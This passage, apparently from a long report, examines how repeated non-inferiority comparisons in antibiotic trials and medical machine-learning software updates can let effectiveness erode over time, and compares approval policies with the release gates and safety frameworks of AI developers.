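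The two simulation studies differ on how much the choice of control matters. Everson-Stewart and Emerson compared always using the approved drug with the highest estimated effect against picking whichever control gave a useless drug the best chance of approval. The worst-case rate was 6.0% under both policies. A weak control offered little advantage because the allowed loss was half the control's effect, so a smaller effect meant a smaller allowed loss. A drug late in the chain might have an inflated estimate, which would make the test easier, but that estimate was also more uncertain, which made the test harder.

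That result depends on using a margin that adjusts to the control and on defining failure relative to placebo. With a fixed margin, a weaker control doesn't make the test stricter. If the aim is to stay close to the best available drug, a new drug that matches a weaker control already falls short. The advice to use the best treatment as the control is therefore sound for fixed-margin trials, even though the choice made almost no difference in the first study.

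For AI models, the stricter definition of harm makes more sense. The nearest equivalent of a placebo is a model with no safety training. Suppose such a model gives harmful help with half of all dangerous requests, and a developer's harm rate has risen from 1% to 3% across its releases. The latest release still looks very safe compared with the untrained model, but it gives three times as many harmful answers as the developer's first model.

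### Diluted comparisons

Patients who switch treatments can help a worse drug pass a non-inferiority trial by making the two groups' results more alike. For example, if the old drug cures 80% of patients and the new one 70%, and 10% of each group switch to the other drug, the groups' cure rates become 79% and 71%. The measured difference is then 8 points instead of the true 10.

With a margin of 10 points, the worse drug would pass about 8% of the time in a trial that has an 80% chance of passing an equally good drug, and almost 10% of the time in a trial that has a 90% chance. These results match the 8–10% in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. A larger trial makes the problem worse because it measures the wrong difference more precisely. If the second trial were four times as large, the worse drug would pass about 25% of the time.

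Researchers often run a second analysis that includes only the patients who kept to their assigned treatment. This can introduce a different bias, as *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* shows with a trial in rheumatoid arthritis. One group was assigned to continue its usual medication, and the other to reduce the dose when the disease allowed. In the reduced-dose group, 37% of patients stayed on continuous treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. In the usual-medication group, 15% had their dose reduced because of mild disease or side effects.

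Excluding all of these patients could make the reduced-dose group healthier and the comparison group sicker, while keeping them in their original groups would make the treatments look more alike. Both analyses supported non-inferiority, but both may have favoured the reduced dose. Dodd (2025), in *Statistical Methods for Handling Non-adherence to Interventions in Randomised Non-inferiority Trials*, warns that agreement between these two analyses does not guarantee a valid conclusion.

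Non-adherence doesn't always help a worse drug. If patients abandon the new drug and take nothing or something even less effective, their group's results get worse and the new drug is less likely to pass.

The choice of patients can hide a difference between treatments even when everyone takes the assigned one. In areas where malaria is common, adults often recover without effective medicine, so a poor drug can look excellent in adults and fail in children. A set of test prompts can have the same weakness. If nine in ten prompts are requests that both models always refuse, a rise of 1 percentage point in the rate of harmful answers to the remaining prompts adds only 0.1 points to the overall harm rate, which is half the margin in the earlier example.

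## What antibiotic trials show about biocreep

We need real trials to find out whether biocreep has happened, since simulations can only show how it might. Antibiotic trials are the best ones to examine, because companies test most antibiotics against existing drugs and critics have worried about these trials for decades.

### Why antibiotics became the central case

A serious infection can kill within days, so doctors can rarely justify giving a placebo. They often have to start treatment before laboratory tests identify the bacterium. In AMR.Solutions' *In Praise of Non-Inferiority*, John Rex, a physician and the chief medical officer of a drug company, explains why it is also hard to show that a new antibiotic is better than an old one. The new drug's main advantage is often that it kills bacteria that resist the old drug. It would cure more patients in a trial only if many patients in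 the group given the old drug had resistant infections, and doctors who suspect resistance should give those patients a drug that works.

High cure rates leave little room for improvement. If the old drug cures 90% of patients and the new one 92%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients per group for an 80% chance of showing that the new drug is better. A non-inferiority trial with a margin of 10 percentage points needs only about 140 per group if both drugs cure 90%.

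Margins for these drugs are usually at least that wide. GAO listed twelve antimicrobials (drugs against bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites) that FDA approved mainly on non-inferiority trials. Eleven had margins between 10 and 20 points, and one had a margin of 5. Margins in later trials were similar. *Reserve antibiotics* (Moja, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 late-stage trials of seven last-resort antibiotics that reached the US and European markets between 2010 and 2023. Fourteen were non-inferiority trials, with margins of 10, 12.5 or 15 points.

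For mild infections, a wide margin can let a useless drug pass a single non-inferiority trial, without a chain of successive comparisons. Suppose that 80% of patients with a sinus infection recover untreated and the active control raises this to 85%. A drug that does nothing would be 5 points worse than the control, within a 10-point margin. Before 2007, FDA approved drugs for sinusitis, ear infections and bronchitis based on non-inferiority trials. Experts told GAO that these infections often clear up without treatment, which makes the control's effect hard to estimate. In guidance issued in 2007 and 2008, FDA warned companies that such trials may not be able to show that a drug for these conditions works.

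### What GAO found in FDA's records

The Pink Sheet's *GAO to report on non-inferiority trials* says GAO began its review at the request of four congressional Democrats and the Republican senator Charles Grassley, who wanted to know how FDA guarded against biocreep in antibiotic approvals. Their request named Ketek, an antibiotic with reported liver toxicity. But GAO examined 175 applications for new drugs of all kinds that companies submitted between fiscal years 2002 and 2009. Ketek was not among them, because its manufacturer had applied earlier.

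Of the 175 applications, 43 included evidence from at least one non-inferiority trial, and 22 of these were for antimicrobials. Companies used such trials in about three quarters of antimicrobial applications. FDA approved 18 of the 43 drugs mainly on this evidence, approved 11 on other evidence, such as a trial against placebo, and turned down 14.

GAO found no evidence of biocreep among the 18. FDA had reviewed nearly all of their active controls and judged them suitable. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely use the same active control again unless the newer drug had proved superior to it. This is close to a best-so-far reference, which is replaced only by something better. In one review, FDA noted that the drug it was approving should not serve as a control in future trials.

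These findings are reassuring about FDA's procedures but are weaker evidence about cure rates. GAO looked at how companies had designed their trials and whether FDA had checked that each drug was better than a placebo, which is a low standard where good treatments exist. GAO also found that some of the active controls had themselves been approved through comparisons with another active drug. FDA's records did not always show whether those earlier trials had demonstrated superiority or only non-inferiority, so GAO could not fully trace the chains of comparisons.

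### Reviews of the trials themselves

In *Novel Antibiotics May Be Noninferior but Are They Becoming Less Effective?*, Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2020) reviewed 175 non-inferiority trials of antibiotics rather than the regulator's files (the match with GAO's 175 applications is a coincidence). They considered two ways new antibiotics could become less effective over time.

The first pattern is that newer antibiotics do consistently worse against their controls than older ones did. For example, the new drugs of one decade might match their controls on average, while those of the next decade fall 3 points short. This could happen even if every trial used the same control. The second pattern, which is biocreep in the strict sense, is that successive trials use less and less effective controls, such as one that cures 85% of patients, then 80%, then 75%. Bai and colleagues found that both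 patterns were rare.

Komorowski, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, looked for the same two patterns in 32 trials of antifungal drugs. Their results suggested that erosion was uncommon there too, but they called the analysis exploratory and warned about the small sample and the risk of bias. In a companion review, Komorowski, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that eight of the 32 trials had a high risk of bias from the way researchers assigned patients to groups, five from missing outcome data and nine from selective reporting of results. Such flaws can hide real erosion or create the false appearance of it.

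In another paper, *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis*, Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021) argue that when patients in antibiotic trials switch treatments, keeping them in their original groups may be the more cautious of the two usual analyses, even though it dilutes the measured difference between treatments.

The choice of controls probably explains much of why biocreep is rare. In the fourteen non-inferiority trials that Moja and colleagues reviewed, none of the seven new antibiotics was the control for another. In nine of the trials the control was meropenem, an older antibiotic, so any losses against it could not add up from one new drug to the next.

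Short chains do exist, however. FDA approved doripenem in fiscal year 2008 for complicated urinary and abdominal infections, and the main evidence included non-inferiority trials with margins of 10 and 15 points. Doripenem was later the control when researchers tested ceftazidime-avibactam, one of the seven last-resort drugs, in complicated urinary infections. The margin in that comparison was 10 points for FDA and 12.5 for the European regulator. Even with the narrower margin at both steps, the margins would have allowed a total loss of almost 20 points, though the actual loss may have been zero.

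Antifungal drugs provide two more examples. The 11 trials in *Antifungal treatment for invasive Candida infections* include two chains of comparisons. The first compares fluconazole with the older drug amphotericin B, then anidulafungin with fluconazole. The second has one trial of caspofungin against amphotericin B and one of micafungin against caspofungin. Researchers also tested micafungin directly against amphotericin B, so any large loss of efficacy over the two steps should have shown up. None of the 11 trials tested anidulafungin directly against amphotericin B.

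### What the reviews could miss

A chain of two trials gives reviewers little data for detecting biocreep. Suppose each trial has 300 patients per group and cure rates are around 80%. The standard error of the difference in cure rates is then about 3.3 percentage points in each trial and about 4.6 points for the sum of the two differences. The observed losses would have to add up to about 9 points to be statistically significant, so a true total loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

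Reviewers could detect smaller losses in effectiveness with more trials to combine, but there are few for any one drug and infection. The seven antibiotics in Moja and colleagues' review had a median of two late-stage trials each, spread across urinary, abdominal, lung and bloodstream infections. A drug might match its comparator against one of these infections and be less effective against another.

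Researchers also keep changing how they define success. Some of the trials counted patients whose symptoms cleared, others counted patients whose bacteria were gone, and others counted survivors. Even trials that used the same broad measure differed in when they checked patients and which patients they included. A control's success rate may fall because the definition became stricter, as Fleming believed had happened with one antifungal drug. A looser definition could also hide a real decline.

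Resistance can also weaken a control, as in Fleming's vancomycin example. Moja and colleagues describe a trial of ceftolozane-tazobactam against levofloxacin in urinary infections, in which 26.5% of patients had bacteria resistant to levofloxacin and 2.7% had bacteria resistant to the new drug. Suppose levofloxacin cures 90% of the infections it can treat and 60% of patients with resistant bacteria recover anyway. Its overall cure rate would be about 82%. A new drug that cured only 83% of the infections it could treat would match that rate in the trial, although it would be 7 points worse in patients whose bacteria both drugs can kill.

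Reviewers who track the success rates of controls might see such a decline, but they would need the resistance figures to explain it. The new drug in this example would be useful where resistance is common, but it would be a poor standard for judging later drugs where levofloxacin still works.

### How often a worse treatment passes

Gladstone and Vach asked how likely a single trial is to pass a treatment that is truly worse than its control, rather than following chains. Their sample was 174 non-inferiority trials from all fields of medicine, drawn from two public registries and four leading medical journals. Of these, 45 concerned infectious diseases.

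For each trial, the researchers simulated 10,000 repetitions with the same margin and number of patients, drawing the new treatment's true effect at random each time. They counted how many of the treatments that passed were worse than the control. The result depends heavily on how many of the candidates are worse to begin with. In the moderate scenario, 69% of candidates are worse than the control. In the median trial, a treatment that passes has a 56% chance of being worse, and this chance is above one half in 64% of trials. In the pessimistic scenario, 84% of candidates are worse, and so are an average of 68% of those that pass.

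The 56% therefore rests on an assumption that may be too pessimistic, and is not a count of bad treatments in real trials. Gladstone and Vach cite two studies that found an average treatment effect close to zero in non-inferiority trials, which would fit their optimistic scenario better. An earlier paper from the same group, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011), found results for 63 of 74 completed trials in a public registry. To the researchers' surprise, the new treatments did slightly better than the controls on average, and they concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average". Gladstone and Vach reply that an average over all of medicine could hide a decline in particular fields.

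The 56% also counts a treatment that is 0.1 points worse the same as one that is 10 points worse. Typical values for a trial in the sample are 635 patients, a control success rate of 82% and a margin of 10 points. With these values, the average candidate in the moderate scenario is about 1.7 points worse than the control. About 57% of the candidates that pass are worse than the control, but the average loss among all that pass is only about half a point. If each treatment that passed became the next control and the candidates declined along with it, ten such steps would lower the success rate by about 5 points.

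Researchers seem to be more careful when lives are at stake. In the moderate scenario, the median chance of a passing treatment being worse was 41% in trials that measured deaths and 58% in the rest. By field, the median was lowest in cancer trials, at 40%, and highest in psychiatry and diabetes trials, at 63%.

Gladstone and Vach propose an extra limit on the margin, narrow enough that fewer than half of the treatments that pass are worse than the control, even if 69% of candidates are. For a control that cures 80% of patients, this would mean a margin of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, depending on the size of the trial. Many antibiotic trials already come close to this, but those with margins of 15 or 20 points do not.

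### Trials of less treatment

New treatments do tend to be worse than the control when they are a reduced form of it, such as a lower dose or a shorter course, though the average over all trials doesn't show this. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2018), in *Do non-inferiority trials of reduced intensity therapies show reduced effects?*, compared trials of these treatments with other non-inferiority trials. The result favoured the control in 77.8% of the reduced-intensity comparisons and in 39.7% of the others.

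This is expected, because cutting back an effective treatment is more likely to weaken it than to strengthen it. It also means that the candidates tend to be less effective than the treatments they are compared with, which a long decline requires.

Shorter antibiotic courses are a common example of reduced treatment. *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections* covers 315 trials, of which 274 (87%) concluded that a shorter course was comparable or non-inferior to a longer one. This is consistent with the finding that reduced treatments usually do slightly worse, because a slightly worse treatment can still pass a non-inferiority trial. Among the review's non-inferiority trials that reported a margin, the average margin was 10 percentage points and the widest was 25.

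A median of 11% of patients in these trials did not follow their assigned course, close to the 10% who switched groups in the earlier example. The dilution may be smaller here, because a patient who stops a ten-day course after eight days has not switched to a five-day course.

Cutting treatment from ten days to five is only one step, and it may be well worth taking. Most trials in the review studied infections that kill few patients, where a small loss of effectiveness matters less but is easier to overlook.

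### When a worse drug keeps its reputation

Doctors can come to see a drug as a standard treatment even after a regulator's advisers find the evidence for it inadequate, as they did with voriconazole. Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2006) examined the medical literature on the drug in *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole*. A trial had found voriconazole significantly inferior to its control, yet the researchers who ran it called the drug a suitable alternative.

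In a second voriconazole trial, patients took voriconazole for 77 days on average but the control drug for only 10, which made a fair comparison impossible. Jørgensen and colleagues randomly sampled 50 later references to the two trials and found that most repeated the unwarranted conclusions without criticism. A researcher who relied on those references to plan a new antifungal trial could have chosen voriconazole as the control in good faith.

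### Tigecycline and the limits of a single test

The antibiotic tigecycline (Tygacil) shows how a single approval can go wrong. FDA approved it in 2005 for complicated skin and abdominal infections, based on four non-inferiority trials with 10-point margins. Later evidence linked it to excess deaths, and in 2013 FDA added a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, to the label.

The trials measured whether patients were cured, which makes a small increase in deaths hard to detect. If a drug raises the death rate by 1 percentage point, a trial with 500 patients per group will record about five extra deaths, which could easily be due to chance. Similarly, an AI model could pass its gate with an acceptable harm rate on the tested prompts while causing some rarer and more serious harm more often.

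But biocreep requires a series of losses, and tigecycline's approval was only one. FDA had already approved all three of its active controls for the same infections, and nothing suggests that earlier losses had weakened them. Tigecycline was also not the control in any of the fourteen non-inferiority trials in Moja and colleagues' review. Even eravacycline, a chemical relative of tigecycline, was tested against ertapenem and meropenem.

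### The case for non-inferiority trials

Defenders of the design argue that society needs new antibiotics before the old ones fail. In his piece for AMR.Solutions, Rex compares them to fire extinguishers, which people should install before a fire. While the old drugs still work, a company can usually show only that its new drug is about as good. If regulators insisted on proof of superiority, companies would have to wait until resistance was widespread and patients had no effective treatment. Rex compares that situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors had no proven drug to give.

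A new drug can also be more useful without curing more people. Exjade, a treatment for iron overload in GAO's review, is a once-daily tablet. The only previous treatment was an infusion that took 8 to 24 hours a day. Many patients would reasonably accept a slightly less effective drug if they could take it as a tablet.

The weak point in this defence is that most trials do not test the new antibiotics on the resistant infections they are meant to treat. Fourteen of the 19 late-stage trials that Moja and colleagues reviewed did not specifically enrol patients with known or suspected infections by highly resistant bacteria. These trials show that the new drugs work about as well as older ones in ordinary infections, but doctors have to infer how well they work when the older ones fail. Moja and colleagues want public funding for further trials after approval to find out. RAPS, a professional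 body for people who work in regulation, reported a similar complaint from researchers who had reviewed recent FDA approvals. The researchers concluded that antibiotics meant to meet a need for better efficacy had reached the market without evidence from real clinical endpoints that they met it.

Even so, the argument for approving a slightly worse antibiotic is strong. It does not justify using the drug as the next active control, and Rex himself insists that patients in the control group should get a treatment that doctors expect to work. After a new antibiotic is approved, doctors can still prescribe the older one if it is better. When a developer replaces an AI model, however, users often lose access to the old one, and a small increase in harm then affects everyone who uses the product.

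## Biocreep in updates to medical machine-learning software

Medical software that reads scans or predicts illness goes through regulatory review before doctors can use it, as drugs do. But its maker can change it quickly, as chatbot makers can, and each new version replaces the old one.

For years FDA approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and every update needed its own review. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency proposed letting companies file a plan listing the changes they expected to make and how they would check them. Once FDA approved the plan, the company would be able to release updates without asking again. FDA did not specify how the checks should work. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, first posted that year, the biostatisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon compared several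 automatic rules for approving updates to see which ones would lead to biocreep.

One example is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. It flagged 87% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of those without one (its specificity). Its maker might want to train it on more scans or add information from patients' health records, and either change could make it better or worse.

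### What counts as an acceptable update

Feng, Emerson and Simon score each model on several measures, called endpoints, where a higher score is better. Let s_k(f) be the true score of the current model f on endpoint k, and let ε_k be the margin for that endpoint. Replacing f with a new model g is acceptable if

s_k(g) ≥ s_k(f) − ε_k for every endpoint k, and s_k(g) > s_k(f) for at least one.

The new model may therefore be worse on any endpoint by up to the margin, as long as it improves on another. The simulations apply this rule to sensitivity and specificity, with the 5-point margin mentioned earlier.

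Allowing some loss makes sense because a program that flags more borderline scans will catch more blockages but also raise more false alarms. A rule against any loss would reject an update that gains 5 points of sensitivity but loses 1 point of specificity. However, the 5-point margin also allows updates that lose more than they gain.

This is how updates with the alternating losses described earlier get approved. Suppose the first version scores 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. The second loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, so it scores 77.5% and 81.25%. The third gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity, so it scores 78.75% on both. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the third version is worse than the first on both endpoints. After eight such updates, both scores are down to 75%.

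Requiring each update to improve at least one endpoint gives less protection as the number of endpoints grows. Suppose there are ten, and each update gains 1.25 points on one and loses 2.5 on each of the other nine. If a different endpoint improves each time, then after ten updates every endpoint has gained once and lost nine times, a net fall of 21.25 points. An AI developer who measures many kinds of harm separately could have this problem if an improvement on any one measure is enough for small losses on the rest to be accepted.

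### Comparing with the last version or the first

In the simulations, the developer proposes a new model at each time step, and the approval policy tests it on data from patients seen after the proposal. A proposal lapses if it has not passed within a set number of steps, usually five. The developer can see which proposals passed and use this to choose the next one.

The simplest policy, called Reset, tests each proposal against the last approved version, with a 5% error rate per test. It is a predecessor gate that also requires improvement on at least one endpoint.

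Another policy, called Baseline, always compares a new version with the first approved one, also with a 5% error rate. A manufacturer could defend it by pointing out that the law only requires a device to be better than care without it. If the first version met that standard, a later version about as good should meet it too.

### Comparing with every approved version

The third policy requires a proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Feng, Emerson and Simon call it BAC, after the "bad approval count" it limits. A bad approval is one where the new model is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version.

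If every verdict is correct, a new model g must satisfy

s_k(g) ≥ (best score of any approved version on endpoint k) − ε_k

for every endpoint. The total loss from the best score is then at most one margin, however many updates there have been. Under Reset, it could be one margin per update. The BAC policy also stops alternating losses, because the new model must beat each earlier version on something. In the example above, the third version fails because it is worse than the first on both endpoints.

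The number of comparisons grows with every approval, but a method called gate-keeping lets the policy avoid making each test stricter. The policy compares the proposal with the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. Suppose there are five approved versions and the proposal is unacceptable only compared with the third. It can be approved only if it wrongly passes that one test. If the test has a 1% error rate, the chance of a bad approval is at most 1%, whatever happens in the other four. All five tests can therefore use a 1% error rate instead of 0.2% each.

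If the policy approves another model while a test is under way, it adds that model to the end of the list. Starting with the oldest version also makes approval more likely if the models have been improving, because the easiest comparisons come first.

### The error budget

Gate-keeping limits the chance of approving any one bad proposal, but a developer who makes many proposals will eventually get a bad one through. If each bad proposal has an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes exceeds one half after 28 bad proposals. Repeated tries can get a worse AI model past a predecessor gate in the same way.

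The BAC policy deals with this by setting an error budget, a limit on the expected number of bad approvals over a recent period. Each proposal gets a share of the budget, which is the error rate for its tests. If proposal i has a share α_i and the whole budget is α, the policy chooses the shares so that

Σ α_i ≤ α,

where the sum covers all the proposals whose testing period ends within the last W time steps. The expected number of bad approvals cannot be larger than the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within the budget.

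The simulations use a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps. With one proposal per step and equal shares, each proposal gets an error rate of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under Reset. When a proposal's testing period leaves the window, its share becomes available again. Without a window, the policy would use up the budget permanently, and later proposals would have almost no chance of passing. But the window also weakens the guarantee, because a budget of 0.2 for every 15 steps allows between two and three bad approvals on average over 200 steps.

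A chatbot developer could use an error budget in the same way. In the earlier example, each gate had a 2.5% error rate and used about 39,000 prompts per model. To keep the total at 2.5% over ten releases, the developer would allot 0.25% to each release. Keeping an 80% chance of passing an equally safe model would then take about 66,000 prompts per model.

A fourth policy, called BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), increases the budget when the developer proves that its models have improved. It makes the same comparisons as BAC but also keeps a benchmark, which only a superior model can replace. To become the new benchmark, a model must be shown to be at least as good as the old one on every endpoint and better on at least one. If B new benchmarks have appeared within the window, the limit becomes

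Σ α_i ≤ α(1 + B).

One new benchmark therefore raises the budget from 0.2 to 0.4, and a second raises it to 0.6. Feng, Emerson and Simon did not let ordinary approvals increase the budget, because a developer could then increase it without limit by alternating between two models, each acceptable as a replacement for the other. A separate budget limits the number of false benchmarks.

### What happened in the simulations

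The first simulation was designed to cause biocreep. At each of its 200 steps, the developer proposed the next of the alternating trades described above. The second simulation had 100 steps. Its proposals improved for the first 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows averages over 50 runs of each simulation.

| Policy | Deteriorating proposals: updates approved | Deteriorating proposals: final sensitivity / specificity | Rising and falling proposals: updates approved | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity / specificity |
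|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% / 78.7% | 0 | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% / 71.9% | 2.7 | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% / 77.8% | 42.4 | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% / 78.1% | 1.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% / 78.2% | 1.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |

With deteriorating proposals, Reset lost about 7 points on both endpoints. It approved only about nine proposals in 200 steps, because proving a gain of 1.25 points takes a lot of data. Most of the loss probably came late in the run, since sensitivity averaged 76.1% over all 200 steps, while a steady decline would have given about 75.2%. The number of patients in each test grew throughout the simulation, which made small gains easier to prove and let more of these trades through.

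BAC approved about one update per run and then blocked the rest, as expected from the example of the third version. Baseline did almost as well, because the first model was good and later proposals were soon worse than it on both endpoints.

Baseline did much worse in the second simulation because its reference was a weak first model that scored about 70%. After the proposals improved to around 80%, Baseline still accepted models well below that, since they were better than the first. It approved about 42 updates, and performance rose and fell with the proposals. Reset did slightly better than BAC here. When the proposals declined, they got worse on both endpoints at once, so they did not meet Reset's requirement for improvement.

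The BAC policy made no bad approvals in either simulation, but each simulation was run only 50 times, so the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% per run. The developer's behaviour was also artificial, especially in the first simulation, where every proposal was a bad trade.

Stricter approval policies delay the benefits of good updates. In another simulation, the developer retrained the model on a growing set of patients for 40 steps. Sensitivity ended at about 95% under every policy that allowed updates, but its average over the run was 82.5% with BAC, 84.0% with Reset and 92.2% when every update was approved automatically. The averages were lower under the stricter policies because weaker versions stayed in use for longer while evidence accumulated.

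BABR was meant to reduce this delay but made little difference. When each proposal was 4 points better than the last approved version on both endpoints, average sensitivity was 75.7% with BABR, 75.3% with BAC and 77.1% with Reset. Feng, Emerson and Simon write that the final models under BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average, but their results table shows both at 80.2%. In the table, the policies differ in how soon they approved the better models.

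### When the best model changes over time

These results assume that patients and data sources stay the same. BAC can tolerate some change, as long as the models keep the same ranking. In one simulation, the current model and the proposals got better and worse together, and the policy still made few bad approvals.

BAC failed when the proposed updates got better as the current model got worse. The proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain moments, and BAC approved some of them. Sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. This gap depends partly on where the cycle stood when the simulation stopped, and the averages over the whole run were closer, at 68.7% and 71.2%. BAC approved fewer than one update per run on average in this setting, so the loss came from single bad approvals rather than a long chain of them.

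Never updating a model can also do harm, because it may become less accurate as patients change. Feng (2020) tested this in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, using hospital records from 2009 to 2019. Without updates, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care made larger errors over the decade, with its average loss (a measure of error) rising from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving a retrained model every quarter without any checks lowered the average loss over the period to 0.075.

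Feng's method runs several approval policies at once, from approving everything to making no predictions, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software can also abstain and leave a case to the doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. On the hospital records, this method kept the average loss at about 0.08, close to that of unchecked approval.

The method guarantees that the average loss will not exceed the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin, if the patient population changes only a limited amount between steps. In Feng's simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining, so the guarantee was fairly loose. It also covers only the average over the whole period, so low losses from an early model could offset high losses from a later one.

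Changes in the test data can also make an update look better than it is. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA (2026) give the example of a score that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after both the model and the test set have changed. The new model may be better, or the new test may be easier. To find out which, they also run the old model on the new test. If it scores 0.8 too, the update has not improved performance on that test.

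Burgon and colleagues call the difference between the two models on the new test "learning". This measure compares only neighbouring versions, so a series of small losses could still add up. Another measure, "retention", scores the new model on older test sets but gives each set less weight as it ages. With four older sets and their weights, the oldest set counts for only about 10% of the score. A slow decline on the original patients could therefore have little effect on retention.

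### Reusing the same test

BAC tests each proposal on newly collected patient data, which is expensive. A company may prefer to reuse one test set for every update, but its developers can then learn from the results which changes do well on those particular patients.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried to exploit this. The first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 patients, with a 10% error rate each time, and in 75% of runs at least one inferior model passed. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

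Under their remedy, the developer learns only whether each change passed, and one error budget covers all the changes the developer might try. Each proposal can depend on all the earlier results, so 15 tests with two outcomes each create 32,767 possible tests to allow for. Dividing the budget equally among them leaves almost nothing for each. The researchers therefore pass an approved change's share on to later tests, and allow for the similarity between successive models. This kept the chance of any bad approval at 10%. In a second simulation, where most changes were beneficial, the best version of the method approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two when the budget was divided equally.

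Another way to avoid overfitting is to generate new test cases for every update. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) does this for AI analysts, language-model agents that choose and run statistical tests. Its budget has no window and never runs out, because update r gets a share of 6/(π²r²) and these shares add up to the whole budget only over infinitely many updates. The first update gets about 61% of the budget and the tenth about 0.6%.

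In two experiments, a language model proposed ten updates to an analyst that was allowed a false-positive rate of 5%. Without this validation, the rate reached 9.8% in a task about whether two drug products are equivalent and 18.3% in a task about whether to launch a product feature. With validation, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The guarantee covers only the kinds of data that the researchers simulated.

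A lifetime budget is more practical when test cases are easy to obtain. In the chatbot example, with a total error of 2.5% divided in this way, the tenth release would need about 98,000 prompts per model and the hundredth about 150,000. Those numbers would be hard to reach with hospital patients but may be realistic for automated tests.

Choosing and testing an update on the same data can mislead, even in a single round. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates that scored higher than the current model on the data used to select them. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of these updates were no better than the current model, or were worse, on separate data. Among updates with gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Selecting an update on one part of the data, judging it on another and requiring a clear minimum gain cut the overall share to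 1.7% or less. Sunaryono judged each update separately, so the results do not show how much such errors would add up over a series of updates.

### Updates to real devices

There have been too few updates to real medical devices to check the simulations against experience. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, found 416 AI devices in FDA's records up to July 2023. Only 101 had been updated, about 1.5 times each, and the records showed retraining on new data for only six devices. Most of the updates added new functions. These sequences of updates are far shorter than the 200 steps in the first simulation, and shorter than the series of models that a chatbot company releases.

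Wu and colleagues also showed in an experiment how much the choice of endpoints matters. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays from one hospital, then retrained them on 5,000 X-rays from another. On average, AUC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. A company that tested only at the new hospital would see an improvement. If it treated each hospital as a separate endpoint with a margin of 0.05, it would see an average loss at the original hospital of more than three times the margin.

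Testing more groups separately makes such losses easier to find but also gives each update more ways to fail. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a gate that checks each group, or slice, of the data and keeps the current model if the new one fails. In its test on a public model, every proposed upgrade failed, including those from a second training method meant to produce more useful upgrades.

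## What AI developers and regulators compare a new model with

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own release rules as safety frameworks. These frameworks usually start with a list of capabilities that would be dangerous in any model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than with a comparison to the previous model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists capability thresholds first among the features the policies share.

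A capability threshold stays the same when a company releases a new model, so it cannot drift the way an active control can. But it only determines when a model needs strong safeguards. People at the company still have to judge whether those safeguards are good enough, and earlier models and competitors' models can influence that judgement.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

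Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, OpenAI cannot excuse a model that gives novices a lot of help by pointing out that its predecessor gave almost as much. The High threshold for AI research also uses a fixed baseline, OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning levels set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has crossed the High threshold, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. The group advises on whether the safeguards meet that standard, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

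Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to set a target for how well each safeguard must work. The framework contains no general figure for these targets, no margin by which a new model may be worse than its predecessor, and no rule that a regression alone blocks a release. A model can fail even if it is safer than its predecessor, and a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests than the last one can still pass if monitoring and access limits make up for it.

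A model that crosses a threshold may still be released. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model rated Critical for cyberattacks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

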